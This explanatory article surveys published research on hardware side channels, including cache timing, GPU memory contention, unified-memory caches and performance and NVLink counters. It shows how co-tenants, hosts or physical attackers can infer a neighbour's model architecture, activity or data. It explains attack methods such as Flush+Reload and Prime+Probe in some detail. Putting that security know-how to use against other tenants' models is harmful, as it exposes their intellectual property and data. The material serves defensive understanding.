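# Side-channel leakage of model weights, sensor data and decisions from shared AI inference hardware

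## What is a hardware side channel, and who shares an inference machine?

A hardware side channel is a by-product of running a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, that reveals information about the computation. Cryptographers have long studied such leaks, because a program that never prints its secret key may still run slightly longer for some keys than for others. The same problem now affects artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies that run models for customers often put several customers' programs on one machine, since a single program rarely keeps expensive hardware busy. Those programs compete for memory and other parts of the machine. Each customer can measure this competition from inside their own program, and the measurements may reveal something about another customer's model, data or results.

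*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. Two customers rent space on one server, and each has a graphics processor (GPU) to itself. The first runs a language model. The second repeatedly reads its own buffer in the server's main memory and times the reads. These reads slow down whenever the first customer's GPU writes to main memory, because both customers' requests go through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles access to that memory. A long period of slow reads means that the first customer's model is producing text. The second customer can detect this without reading the first customer's memory, querying the model or having administrator rights.

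The effect ranges from obvious to barely measurable. In a controlled test, activity on the first GPU added 336 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to reads that normally took 845. When the two customers used different memory controllers, the delay shrank to 0.3 nanoseconds. A real language model, on another machine, added only about 6 nanoseconds to a baseline of 872. That is far too little to notice in a single read, so the researchers took the median of the reads in each half second. This let them detect nine of ten requests in the part of the recording held back for testing. The method also required a model that kept part of its data in main memory, outside the GPU, and so generated steady traffic.

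The same paper also demonstrates a covert channel, a hidden link between two cooperating programs. A program on the first GPU deliberately sent a message by writing to memory for a 1 and pausing for a 0, and its partner on the other GPU decoded 20 bits per second with almost no errors. This proves that a signal can pass between the GPUs, but not that a customer's program would leak data to an attacker, because that program isn't designed to write in neat bursts that a listener can decode.

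### What a model consists of

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) defines a network's architecture as the number, types and dimensions of its layers and the connections between them. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs, such as a prompt, a photograph or a sensor reading.

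These secrets differ greatly in size. A description of a model's architecture fits on a page. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that weights can number in the billions, whereas a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length. At 20 bits per second, the covert channel described above would take 13 seconds to send a 256-bit key. It would take about 25 years to send a billion 16-bit weights, even with the sender cooperating.

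Inference is mostly matrix multiplication. To run a batch of eight inputs through a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 500, the program stacks the inputs into a matrix of 8 rows and 1,000 columns and multiplies it by a weight matrix of 1,000 rows and 500 columns. A simple function then adjusts each number in the resulting matrix of 8 rows and 500 columns. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, slide small filters across a picture. Yan and colleagues explain that software commonly turns this into matrix multiplication too, by laying out the patches of the picture as columns and the filters as rows.

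This is why architecture is the easiest thing to leak. The dimensions of the matrices determine how many multiplications the machine performs and how much memory it touches, and both have effects outside the program. The values inside the matrices mostly have no such effects, because multiplying by 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7 on ordinary hardware. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason why resource sharing had by then exposed the structure of networks but not their weights. The rule has exceptions wherever software skips work depending on the values it processes.

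### The parts that programs share

A central processor (CPU) contains several cores, each able to run a program, and a hierarchy of caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. *FLUSH+RELOAD*, by Yarom and Falkner, reports measurements on an Intel chip with a typical layout. Each of its four cores has two levels of private cache, and all four share a third level of 6 megabytes, called the last-level cache. Data moves in and out of the caches in 64-byte blocks called lines. Each line of memory can be stored in only one small group of places in a cache, called a cache set.

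An ordinary program can tell whether a line was in the cache by timing a read of it. On that chip, a read from the nearest cache took about 44 processor cycles, including timing overhead, while over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290.

A GPU is arranged similarly, on a larger scale. Its compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, share a level-two (L2) cache and the GPU's own memory and memory controllers. A program gives the GPU work as kernels, which are functions that the GPU runs across many compute units at once. A model runs as a long sequence of kernels. In 2018, Yan and colleagues wrote that companies generally ran inference on CPUs. Large models now run mainly on GPUs, though a CPU still sends the GPUs their work.

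Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the machine translates into physical ones using page tables that record where each block of memory (a page) is stored. Looking up a page table is slow, so processors keep recent translations in a separate cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025) lists TLBs and page tables among the sources of timing leaks because, as with ordinary caches, a translation already in the buffer comes back faster than one that is not. GPUs and other devices that read main memory directly use a separate translation unit with its own buffer. Song and colleagues attribute their signal largely to this unit, which has to consult page tables in main memory when a neighbour's model accesses many different pages.

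The remaining shared parts are the links. PCIe connects each GPU to the host (the CPU and main memory), and on many servers NVIDIA's NVLink connects the GPUs to one another. Processors also contain hardware performance counters, registers that count events such as cache misses or bytes transferred.

### Two ways to measure a cache

Cache attacks predate the AI services they now threaten. In *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) used the state of the CPU cache to learn which parts of memory another process was using, and worked from that towards its encryption key. The journal version (Osvik et al., 2010) stresses that the spying process needs no privileges and that memory protection, sandboxing and virtualization do not stop it. Those defences control which data a program may read, but not how long a permitted read takes.

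Flush+Reload works when the spy and victim share memory, as they often do. An operating system normally keeps a single copy of a common software library for all the programs that use it, and some systems also search memory for identical pages and merge them. Programs cannot alter the shared copy, but the spy can remove one line of it from the cache, wait, and then read the line again. The read is fast if the victim used the line in the meantime, because that brought it back into the cache, and slow if nobody did. By repeating this, the spy can record when the victim ran a particular piece of code. In Yarom and Falkner's experiment, the spy and victim ran in separate virtual machines, and the record of a single decryption or signature revealed an average of 96.7% of the bits of a secret key.

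The method is precise to a single cache line, but lecture slides from TU Graz (2025) list two conditions. The spy needs an instruction that removes a chosen line from the cache, which web scripts, for example, don't have, and also needs shared memory. An operator can remove the second condition by not sharing memory pages between customers.

Prime+Probe requires the attacker and victim to share a cache, but not memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and reads the same data again. Slow reads mean that another program has pushed some of that data out of the cache. The attacker learns which cache set was used but not which memory line, and many lines compete for each set, so unrelated programs can look like the victim.

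Both methods detect a trace that the victim leaves behind. The timing in Song and colleagues' experiment relies instead on contention, the slowdown that one program causes another when both need the same resource at the same moment. This signal disappears when the victim stops. Emptying the caches between customers can remove a trace, but it does not prevent contention between programs running at the same time.

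### Forms of sharing

What a neighbour can measure depends first on how the operator has divided the machine. NVIDIA describes the basic options in its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) guide (2025) and the versions for virtual machines in separate documentation.

| Arrangement | How customers divide the hardware | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Each program gets the whole GPU in turn | Compute units, caches and GPU memory |
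| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Each virtual machine has reserved GPU memory and takes turns at computing | Compute units and other engines |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Programs run at the same time, with an optional cap on compute units | Scheduling hardware, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth |
| MIG | Each instance has its own compute units, L2 cache banks and memory controllers | The board, its power supply and the host |
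| Time slicing inside a MIG instance | Programs take turns within one instance | Everything in that instance |
| Whole GPUs in one server | Each customer has a complete GPU | Main memory, its controllers and sometimes the links between GPUs |

The term "time slicing" covers products with different levels of protection. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time slicing in Kubernetes, a widely used system that distributes programs over machines, provides no memory or fault isolation between programs. For time-sliced virtual GPUs, NVIDIA promises strong isolation of both. In either case, customers take turns on the same compute units, so a program may still detect how long its neighbour's turns last. The weaker form is commercially attractive. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* says that it works on every NVIDIA GPU type Amazon rents out, and recommends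 it for programs that use little of the GPU, such as inference services that sit idle between requests.

MIG instead divides the hardware in space, into as many as seven instances, and NVIDIA offers it on its current Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper GPUs. It separates instances from each other but does not protect programs that share an instance. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran two of its three main experiments with spy and victim inside the same instance. This set-up is realistic, since NVIDIA supports time-sliced virtual machines within an instance on two of its Blackwell server cards and suggests the arrangement for running several light inference services in each instance.

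Sharing also occurs outside data centres. Cameras, drones and vehicles run models on small onboard computers. If a car's computer runs one supplier's pedestrian detector beside another supplier's navigation software, the two suppliers share a machine just as two cloud customers do, though neither would think of the other as a tenant.

### Three kinds of attacker

An unprivileged co-tenant is a customer whose program runs on the victim's machine with only the rights of an ordinary user. Song and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both assume this attacker. The attacker must first get onto the victim's machine, which Yan and colleagues assume is possible with techniques from earlier work. An unprivileged co-tenant can still know a lot about the victim. The one in *PolicySniff* knows which model the victim runs, which tasks it performs and in what order, and has rehearsed on the same GPU.

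A malicious host or cloud operator controls the operating system and decides which programs run where. On an ordinary machine, this attacker can read the customer's memory directly and needs no side channel. Side channels become useful when the customer uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where the processor encrypts memory and blocks even the machine's owner from reading it. The operator can still observe timing and counters, and is far better placed to do so than any co-tenant.

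Someone with physical access can attach instruments to the hardware. Mohammadi and colleagues describe probes on power lines and antennas that pick up electromagnetic emissions. They consider cameras, drones and vehicles especially exposed because strangers can get hold of them. Liu and colleagues describe probes on the wires between a chip and its memory, which show the addresses in use even if the data is encrypted. Such equipment has recovered things that no cloud customer can measure. A successful laboratory attack with an antenna is therefore poor evidence about the risk from a co-tenant, and a defence against co-tenants may be useless against an operator.

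### How to read the accuracy figures

Suppose a spy watches a neighbour's model for 100 short intervals, and the model is busy in 20 of them. The spy labels 25 intervals "busy" and is right about 15 of them. The spy also correctly labels 70 of the 80 idle intervals. The spy's accuracy is therefore 85%, compared with 80% for labelling every interval "idle".

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each class. The spy caught 15 of 20 busy intervals (75%) and 70 of 80 idle ones (87.5%), so its balanced accuracy is about 81%. Always answering "idle" would score 0% on busy intervals and 100% on idle ones, which averages to 50%. Tossing a coin would also score 50% on average, so 50% is the chance level for two classes. With ten classes the chance level is 10%, so a score of 40% is below chance for two classes but four times chance for ten.

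The F1 score measures performance only on the class of interest, here "busy". It combines precision, the share of "busy" labels that were right (15 of 25, or 60%), with recall, the share of busy intervals that the spy found (15 of 20, or 75%). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.67 here. It has no fixed chance level. Answering "busy" every time would score 0.33 in this example, and more if the neighbour were busy more often.

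The correction matters when one class is more common than the other. In Song and colleagues' test on a real language model, a spy who always answered "busy" would have been right 76.3% of the time without measuring anything. Their detector's balanced accuracy was 88.5%. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, with 24 cases of each class, the attack classified 47 of 48 correctly. Because the classes were equal in size, plain and balanced accuracy were both 97.9%.

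## How does a shared cache reveal a model's architecture?

Software usually splits a neural network's matrix multiplications into pieces small enough to fit in the processor's caches. An attacker whose program shares a cache with the network can count those pieces and infer the size of each layer. Yan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Cache Telepathy*, released in 2018 and presented at USENIX Security in 2020. They attacked two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on a workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon processor. The attacker's program and the network ran under the same operating system, not in a commercial cloud.

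An architecture has commercial value because finding a good one takes a lot of trial and error. Knowing it also helps with further attacks, since several older methods for copying a model from its answers, or for testing whether a record was in its training data, assume the attacker knows the architecture. An attacker who doesn't know it has to guess one, train a model with it for hours or days, compare that model with the victim, and start again if they don't match.

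### From a layer to a matrix

A convolutional layer might have a 56 by 56 input with 64 channels, meaning 64 numbers at each position, and apply 128 filters of size 3 by 3. Each filter covers 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers at a time, and a border of zeros around the input allows the filter to be centered on all 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions.

The software copies each of these 3,136 patches into a row of 576 numbers and writes each filter as a column of 576. Some software swaps rows and columns, which makes no difference here. The layer is now one multiplication of a 3,136 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 128 matrix. The result has a row for each position and a column for each filter.

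Suppose a spy learns these three dimensions. The 128 is the number of filters, and 3,136 is the size of the output picture, 56 by 56. The 576 is the number of channels multiplied by the area of a filter. Few combinations fit, because filters are nearly always square and their width is usually odd. A 5 by 5 filter would need 576 ÷ 25 = 23.04 channels, and widths of 7, 9 and 11 don't give whole numbers either. That leaves 1 by 1 filters on 576 channels, or 3 by 3 filters on 64 channels.

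The number of filters in the previous layer settles the choice, because each filter produces one channel of the next layer's input. If the previous multiplication had 64 filters, this layer has 64 input channels. Then 576 ÷ 64 = 9, and the filter width is the square root of 9, which is 3.

An attacker can also use the number of matrix multiplications to work out the architecture. In the software that Yan and colleagues studied, a fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, needs one multiplication for a whole batch of images, while a convolutional layer needs one for each image. The attacker can therefore find the batch size by counting identical multiplications in a row, then divide the total number of convolutional multiplications by it to get the number of convolutional layers.

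### From cache activity to the matrix

An attacker still has to learn the matrix dimensions from outside. OpenBLAS, an open-source library that many AI programs use for matrix multiplication, cuts matrices into tiles and works through them in three nested loops, one for each dimension. The tile sizes are in the source code, so an attacker who knows the number of tiles can put bounds on each dimension.

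If a tile covers 512 rows, for example, the layer above needs seven tiles for its 3,136 rows, because six would cover only 3,072. A spy who counts seven tiles knows that the matrix has between 3,073 and 3,584 rows.

The spy can narrow this further by timing the tiles. OpenBLAS avoids leaving a tiny tile at the end by making the last two tiles equal. In this example it would use five tiles of 512 rows and two of 288. If the time for a tile is proportional to its size, each of the last two takes 56.25% as long as a full one. The spy can then calculate the total number of rows as 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136.

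The spy counts tiles by watching the library's code rather than the victim's data. Before multiplying, OpenBLAS copies parts of each matrix into a compact buffer. It has one function for copying the left-hand matrix, another for copying the right-hand matrix, and a third for multiplying. The order and number of calls depend on the number of tiles, and each call brings the function's code into the cache. The spy watches these functions instead of the loops because the loops' instructions sit on the same cache line or on lines very close together, so it cannot tell the loops apart.

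In one recording, made with Prime+Probe, the left-hand copying function ran once, the right-hand one ran 11 times, and the left-hand one then ran twice more. Yan and colleagues could tell from this that the left-hand matrix had three tiles in one direction. They found Prime+Probe as accurate as Flush+Reload on single multiplications, but used Flush+Reload for the complete networks. The evidence on those networks therefore comes from a spy who shared the library's memory pages with the victim.

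If a dimension is smaller than two full tiles, the spy has no full tile to compare with and learns only a range. This happened often in the middle of ResNet-50. For one layer, the spy learned only that the product of channels and filter area was between 68 and 384. The previous layer appeared to have 118 filters, so the product had to be 118 times a square number. Only 118 × 1 fits, since 118 × 4 is 472, so the layer had 1 by 1 filters. The figure of 118 was slightly wrong, but designers usually choose multiples of 64, and rounding to the nearest one gives 128.

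ResNet-50 also contains shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. This addition makes the pause before the next multiplication longer than expected from the matrix sizes. In the first module of the network, Yan and colleagues found such a pause at the fourth layer. Only the first layer's output was the same size as the fourth's, so they concluded that a shortcut joined the two.

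A shared cache does not reveal every architectural choice. For example, a network can shrink an image with a pooling layer, which merges neighbouring positions, or with a stride, which makes the filter skip positions. Both shrink the next matrix by the same amount, so the spy has to consider both possibilities.

### How large is the reduction?

Yan and colleagues report their results as the number of architectures that an attacker would still have to consider.

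| Network | Without the side channel | With it, victim using OpenBLAS | With it, victim using Intel MKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Over 4 × 10^35 | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | Over 5.8 × 10^46 | 512 | 6,144 |

The starting numbers count every combination of layer settings the researchers allowed. Each convolutional layer could have one of 32 numbers of filters and one of 11 filter widths, which makes 352 options, and each fully connected layer could have one of six sizes. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, which gives more than 10^35 combinations.

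The conference version by Yan and colleagues gives a far smaller starting number of possibilities for VGG-16, just over 5.4 × 10^12 rather than over 10^35, but the same final 16. The smaller number equals 352^5, which suggests that they counted one layer from each of the network's five blocks, since the convolutional layers within a block are nearly identical. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how one counts the starting possibilities.

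The number of candidate architectures left after the attack is a better measure of the damage. If training each candidate takes a day, an attacker with one machine could test 16 in about two weeks, but testing 6,144 would take almost 17 years. An attacker with many machines could divide the work.

Being closed source did not protect MKL. Yan and colleagues inspected the compiled program and found the tile sizes by giving it larger and larger matrices until the number of tiles went up. MKL leaked less than the other library because it treats small matrices differently, and the last part of ResNet-50 has many of them.

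These results look somewhat better than an attack on a secret model would, because the researchers assumed square filters and filter counts in multiples of 64. Those assumptions suit VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but may not suit an unusual design. Both networks were also public, so the experiment shows that the method can find a known architecture, though not the weights. The starting numbers, however, make the results look worse, because they were calculated as if the attacker already knew how many layers there are and of what type, which a real attacker would have to find out.

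### Function calls and compiled models

Cache Telepathy needs a matrix library that the attacker has studied. DeepRecon, which Hong, Davinroy and colleagues also published in 2018, works one level higher, in the AI framework. Frameworks such as TensorFlow have separate functions for different kinds of layer, and DeepRecon uses Flush+Reload to see when the victim calls them. The sequence of calls gives the sequence of layers almost directly. For instance, a call to a pooling function would distinguish pooling from stride, which matrix sizes alone cannot do. The attacker must know the framework and share its code in memory with the victim.

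GANRED, by Liu and Srivastava (2020), removes both requirements, because its attacker uses Prime+Probe and does not analyse the library. The attacker runs candidate networks, records their cache activity, and changes the candidates until the recording matches the victim's. This requires a machine that behaves like the victim's and software that runs the candidates as the victim's would.

A deep-learning compiler turns a model into a standalone program with its own code for each layer. This defeats an attack like DeepRecon, because there may be no framework function or shared library for a spy to watch. But the compiler also arranges the program's loops to make good use of the cache, and the resulting pattern of data accesses still depends on each layer's dimensions. DeepCache, which Liu, Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, uses this pattern to attack compiled models.

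### Caches inside GPUs

All these attacks target inference on CPUs, but a spy can also use the caches inside a GPU.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), by Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, used an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server in which several GPUs can read one another's memory. The spy program ran on one GPU but reserved a buffer in the memory of another. Reads of that buffer passed through the other GPU's L2 cache, so the program could carry out Prime+Probe on that cache from its own GPU.

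The researchers repeated this for many cache sets to build a picture of hits and misses over time, which they call a memorygram. Different programs produce different memorygrams, so the researchers used them to recognise high-performance computing programs. They then studied deep learning applications.

This is a weaker result than Cache Telepathy's. The spy can recognise only programs it has recorded before, so it cannot correctly label a network missing from those recordings. The attack also depends on permission to reserve memory on someone else's GPU, which an operator renting out separate GPUs has no need to grant. The hardware is also old. SC Magazine's *Novel multi GPU targeted side channel attacks examined* identifies the system as based on Pascal, a GPU generation NVIDIA introduced in 2016.

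Restricting access to precise clocks, which ordinary cache attacks need, is not enough to protect a GPU cache. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works without a precise clock on NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs, which are several generations newer than Pascal. The spy invalidates data in the cache and then compares stored values to find out whether the victim disturbed them. The researchers used this to identify websites that a user visited, but did not reconstruct a neural network.

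### When the CPU and GPU share memory

Most servers give the CPU and the GPU separate memories. Some newer machines use unified memory, which lets both work on the same data without copying it. This gives a program on the CPU a route to a model on the GPU.

*SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied the Apple M1, whose CPU and GPU share a system-level cache. Data that the GPU reads goes straight into this cache, but data that the CPU reads goes into the CPU's own caches first and moves to the shared one only when those fill up. A spy on the CPU therefore has to overflow the CPU's own caches to fill the shared cache, after which the attack is ordinary Prime+Probe.

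Earlier attacks on Apple chips could measure only how much of the shared cache was in use. Xu and colleagues worked out how the M1 assigns memory addresses to cache sets, which Apple does not publish, and could then monitor individual sets. This signal was fine enough for two cooperating programs to send 62,500 bits per second through the cache, about 3,000 times the rate of the channel between GPUs that Song and colleagues built.

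In their attacks on real models, Xu and colleagues targeted users' data rather than architectures. Layers of different sizes access different amounts of memory, so the same recordings probably also contain information about architecture. The experiments do not show how much of that information a spy could recover.

NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU, leaks in a related way. Its GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and access counters track those reads. When the GPU reads the same 64-kilobyte page often enough, a driver (the software that manages the GPU) moves that page into the GPU's own memory. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that customers share both the counters and the driver, even when each customer has a separate MIG instance.

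The counters behave much like a cache. They have room for only a limited number of pages, so a busy neighbour can push out the spy's counts and prevent a move that the spy expected. The spy could use this signal to tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy. The spy can also measure how long the driver takes to move a page, which is longer when the driver is handling a neighbour's requests. Using these delays, the spy could identify language models with about 90% accuracy. The candidates were small public models, such as DistilGPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

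NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue. It said the leak was coarse and that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink, the connection between the processors. The researchers reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since picking a model from a known list is much easier than reconstructing a secret design. But many companies adapt a public model by training it further, which usually leaves the architecture unchanged. A spy who can recognise the original model from its delays can then look up every layer and dimension in its published description.

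## What do hardware performance counters reveal about a neighbour?

Chip makers build performance counters to help programmers speed up slow software. A programmer who learns that a program misses the cache on every second read, for example, can rearrange its data. In *SPY-PMU*, Bepary, Basu and colleagues used an Intel laptop processor that can count more than 150 types of event, four at a time. NVIDIA's GPUs count memory transfers, instructions, delays, and hits and misses in each cache. A cache attacker has to infer this activity by timing reads, so access to the counters makes spying much easier.

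### Whose events does a counter include?

Some counters record only the events of the program that reads them, but they still leak information about a neighbour because the two programs compete for shared hardware such as the cache. Suppose a spy's program reads the same 1,000 blocks of data repeatedly, and its counter normally shows 20 cache misses per round. If the count jumps to 300, another program has probably pushed about 280 of those blocks out of the cache. The spy learns that a neighbour is using the cache heavily, but not what for.

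Other counters add up the events of everyone who uses a piece of hardware, so a spy can work out its neighbours' total activity by subtracting its own, without having to compete with them for the hardware. If the spy has sent 100 megabytes over a link and the counter shows 740, the neighbours have sent 640.

A user with enough privileges can also count another program's events separately. An ordinary co-tenant can't do this, but several of the most accurate published results depend on it.

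### What spies learn from their own counters

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) showed that a program's own performance counters can reveal information about another program on the same GPU. They thought Prime+Probe was virtually impossible on a GPU, because thousands of threads share small caches and a spy can't tell which thread caused a miss. They instead used counters, which add up events over a kernel's whole run. *Spy in the GPU-box* later carried out Prime+Probe from a second GPU.

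The spy and the victim ran on one GPU at the same time, which MPS allows. The spy launched a long series of short kernels that used the caches, the memory and the arithmetic units on every compute unit, and read its counters after each kernel. When the victim used one of these resources, the spy's readings changed.

The victim was a small neural network from Rodinia, a collection of test programs. The researchers varied the size of its input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. A classifier that compares each new recording with the three most similar earlier ones identified the size with an F1 score of 86.6%. If the sizes were the 11 powers of two in that range, a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

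This falls far short of stealing a model, since the attacker already knew the program and had to find only one number. But the attack needed only an ordinary user's rights. The same method identified which of 200 popular websites a browser was displaying, with an F1 score of 92.7%. In that experiment the spy and the browser took turns on the GPU, because the GPU did not run compute and graphics kernels at the same time.

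Leaky DNN (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this turn-taking approach to neural networks. When a time-sliced GPU switches from the victim to the spy, the victim has displaced some of the spy's data, so the spy's next kernel has to fetch it again. The extra memory traffic appears in the spy's own counters and varies with what the victim has just done. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences, to infer the victim's layers and their settings from a series of these readings.

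The victims in these experiments were models being trained, not models answering customers' requests. Training makes spying easier because the victim runs the same sequence of layers for every batch of data, often thousands of times. A spy has fewer chances to collect readings from a service that answers only occasional requests.

### Counting the victim's events

In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues tried to recover the complete sequence of layers in a network the attacker had never seen. For each GPU kernel, they recorded how long it ran, how much data it read and wrote, and the ratio of its input to its output. Different layers can look alike on these measures, so a classifier that judged each kernel separately got about 30% wrong on average, and more than half wrong in deeper networks.

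Hu and colleagues reduced the errors by treating the task as speech recognition. A listener can often guess a missed word from the words around it, and layers also follow one another in typical patterns. For instance, designers rarely put a fully connected layer straight after a convolutional one. The team generated 8,500 random networks and used most of them to train the kind of model used in speech recognition.

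They measured its errors by counting the layers they had to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, then dividing by the true number of layers. The error rate was 0.017 for VGG-19, or about two corrections per hundred layers, 0.040 for ResNet-34, and 0.144 for NASNet, a much more complicated design produced by an automated search.

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with physical access to a device containing a GPU, who taps the memory bus or picks up electromagnetic emissions. They used performance counters on an NVIDIA K40 to emulate what the tap would show, instead of building one. Their error rates therefore come from fairly clean measurements of the victim's own kernels. The average error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16 as they increased the added random noise from 5% to 30%. A co-tenant who can observe the victim only through contention would get much poorer measurements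 than even the noisy ones.

The study also shows why even an imperfect copy of an architecture is useful to attackers. Very slight changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and attackers often prepare these changes on a substitute network. When Hu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, between 14.6% and 25.5% of attempts succeeded with substitutes from other families, and 43% succeeded with larger versions of ResNet. With substitutes built from the recovered architecture, 75.9% succeeded, although the researchers had partly guessed the layer dimensions.

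EZClone, by O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023), needs less data than DeepSniffer. DeepSniffer uses the order of the kernels, whereas EZClone uses only totals for the whole run, such as the time the GPU spent in each kernel. The researchers reported 100% accuracy in identifying the image-recognition architectures that come with PyTorch, an AI framework, but the attacker only has to pick from a list. The attack also requires a profile of the victim's run, which an ordinary co-tenant on a properly configured machine cannot get.

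Work on CPU counters has the same limitation. Bepary and colleagues ran 123 programs from stress-ng, a collection that puts different parts of a computer under load, and recorded 81 types of event. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the program correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

The attacker in this experiment has administrator rights on the shared machine, perhaps after breaking in through another flaw, and sends the readings elsewhere for analysis. This makes the attacker more like a malicious host than a co-tenant. The programs were also easy to tell apart, because many of them exercise one part of the machine as hard as they can. The processor counts only four events at once, so covering all 81 took at least 21 runs of each program, and a real user would seldom repeat the same task so neatly. The experiment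 shows that CPU counters contain enough information to identify a program, but it doesn't show that one cloud customer can use them to identify another's model.

### What makes a pattern distinctive?

In all of these attacks, the attacker first runs known programs on similar hardware, records the counters, and labels each recording. A classifier then finds the label whose recordings best match the victim's. A pattern gives away a secret only by resembling one set of stored profiles more than the others, not by being anomalous.

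As with memorygrams, the classifier can name only programs that the attacker has recorded, so the accuracy figures don't apply to any others. A new software version or a second busy neighbour can also change the pattern, and the attacker may then have to record everything again. DeepSniffer is more flexible because it was trained to recognise individual layers, which it can piece together into a network it has never seen, but it also needed labelled recordings for that training.

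Counter profiles can identify more than which program is running. Some researchers have trained classifiers to recognise which answer a model gives or what happens inside an encrypted virtual machine, and defenders use the profiles to look for attacks.

### NVIDIA restricts the counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. In a notice of 9 November, NVIDIA (2018) confirmed that the counters might give access to application data through a side channel, and promised a new driver. It rated the severity at 2.2 out of 10, assuming that the attack is complex, requires some action by a user and reveals little.

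The notice also states that the attacker needs local access, and NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, repeats this. This requirement is more reassuring for the owner of a desktop computer than for a company that rents out shares of a GPU, because an attacker can get local access by becoming a customer.

The fix came in February 2019. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) lists new drivers for its consumer, workstation and data-centre GPUs, and for its virtual GPU software. After installing them, administrators had to follow further instructions to restrict the counters.

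NVIDIA says its drivers have restricted access to the counters by default since version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. On Linux, only the root user and others with a specific administrative right can read them, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*. An administrator can "accept the security risk" and open them to everyone. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* describes a similar default for Windows. On NVIDIA's computers for vehicles and embedded devices, a user needs root access to read the counters, and the system's builder must have included profiling support.

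From driver series 610, Linux administrators can let a user profile either only that user's own work on the GPU or the whole device. The spy in *Rendered Insecure* saw only its own events, so an operator who gave every customer the narrower permission on a shared GPU might reopen the leak that NVIDIA closed in 2019. None of these studies tested how much a spy could learn this way on a current GPU.

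### Counters on the links between GPUs

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports that some NVLink counters directly reveal a neighbour's traffic. The counters measure the data that each GPU sends and receives. Most come in a "user" version and a "total" version, and NVIDIA had not documented the difference. To find it, the researchers had a spy program send data steadily over a link while another program, the 3D graphics tool Blender, drew five frames. The "user" counters showed only the spy's traffic, while the "total" counters also showed five bursts from Blender.

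A spy can learn the direction of traffic as well as its amount, because sending and receiving have separate counters. The spy can also read each of a GPU's links separately.

The researchers used this to identify 18 programs: eight simulations of molecules and ten neural networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The networks were being trained, with each batch of data split across several GPUs. GPUs that train together must exchange updates to the weights, so the amount of traffic depends partly on the size of the model. The spy program ran on a different GPU but in the same virtual machine or on the same server, and combined the counters with timings of its own transfers.

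The table gives the best F1 score in each arrangement. The researchers used their own DGX-1 server, with P100 GPUs, and rented V100 GPUs from Google Cloud.

| GPUs the victim used | DGX-1, timing only | DGX-1, timing and counters | Google Cloud, timing only | Google Cloud, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

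The counters contributed little to the 97.78% accuracy. The researchers recorded each program 50 times and set aside 180 recordings, a fifth of the total, for testing. The best results with and without counters differ by about two of those 180 recordings. The counters helped far more on the DGX-1, and when the victim on Google Cloud used eight GPUs.

Reading the counters through profiling software is also slow. Zhang and colleagues built two covert channels over NVLink. The slow software limited the counter-based channel to about 1,900 bits per second, while the timing-based one carried about 70,600. The counter readings were also noisy, and that channel made more errors.

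### From one virtual machine to another

Hardware performance counters can reveal activity in another virtual machine even when the two machines never communicate. In one test, the victim's machine had GPUs 0 and 1, the spy's had GPUs 2 and 3, and an unused NVLink connection joined GPU 1 to GPU 2. When Blender sent data between GPUs 0 and 1, the counters on GPU 2 also changed, although none of that data crossed the link to the spy. The readings did not show all of the victim's traffic, but they consistently rose and fell with it.

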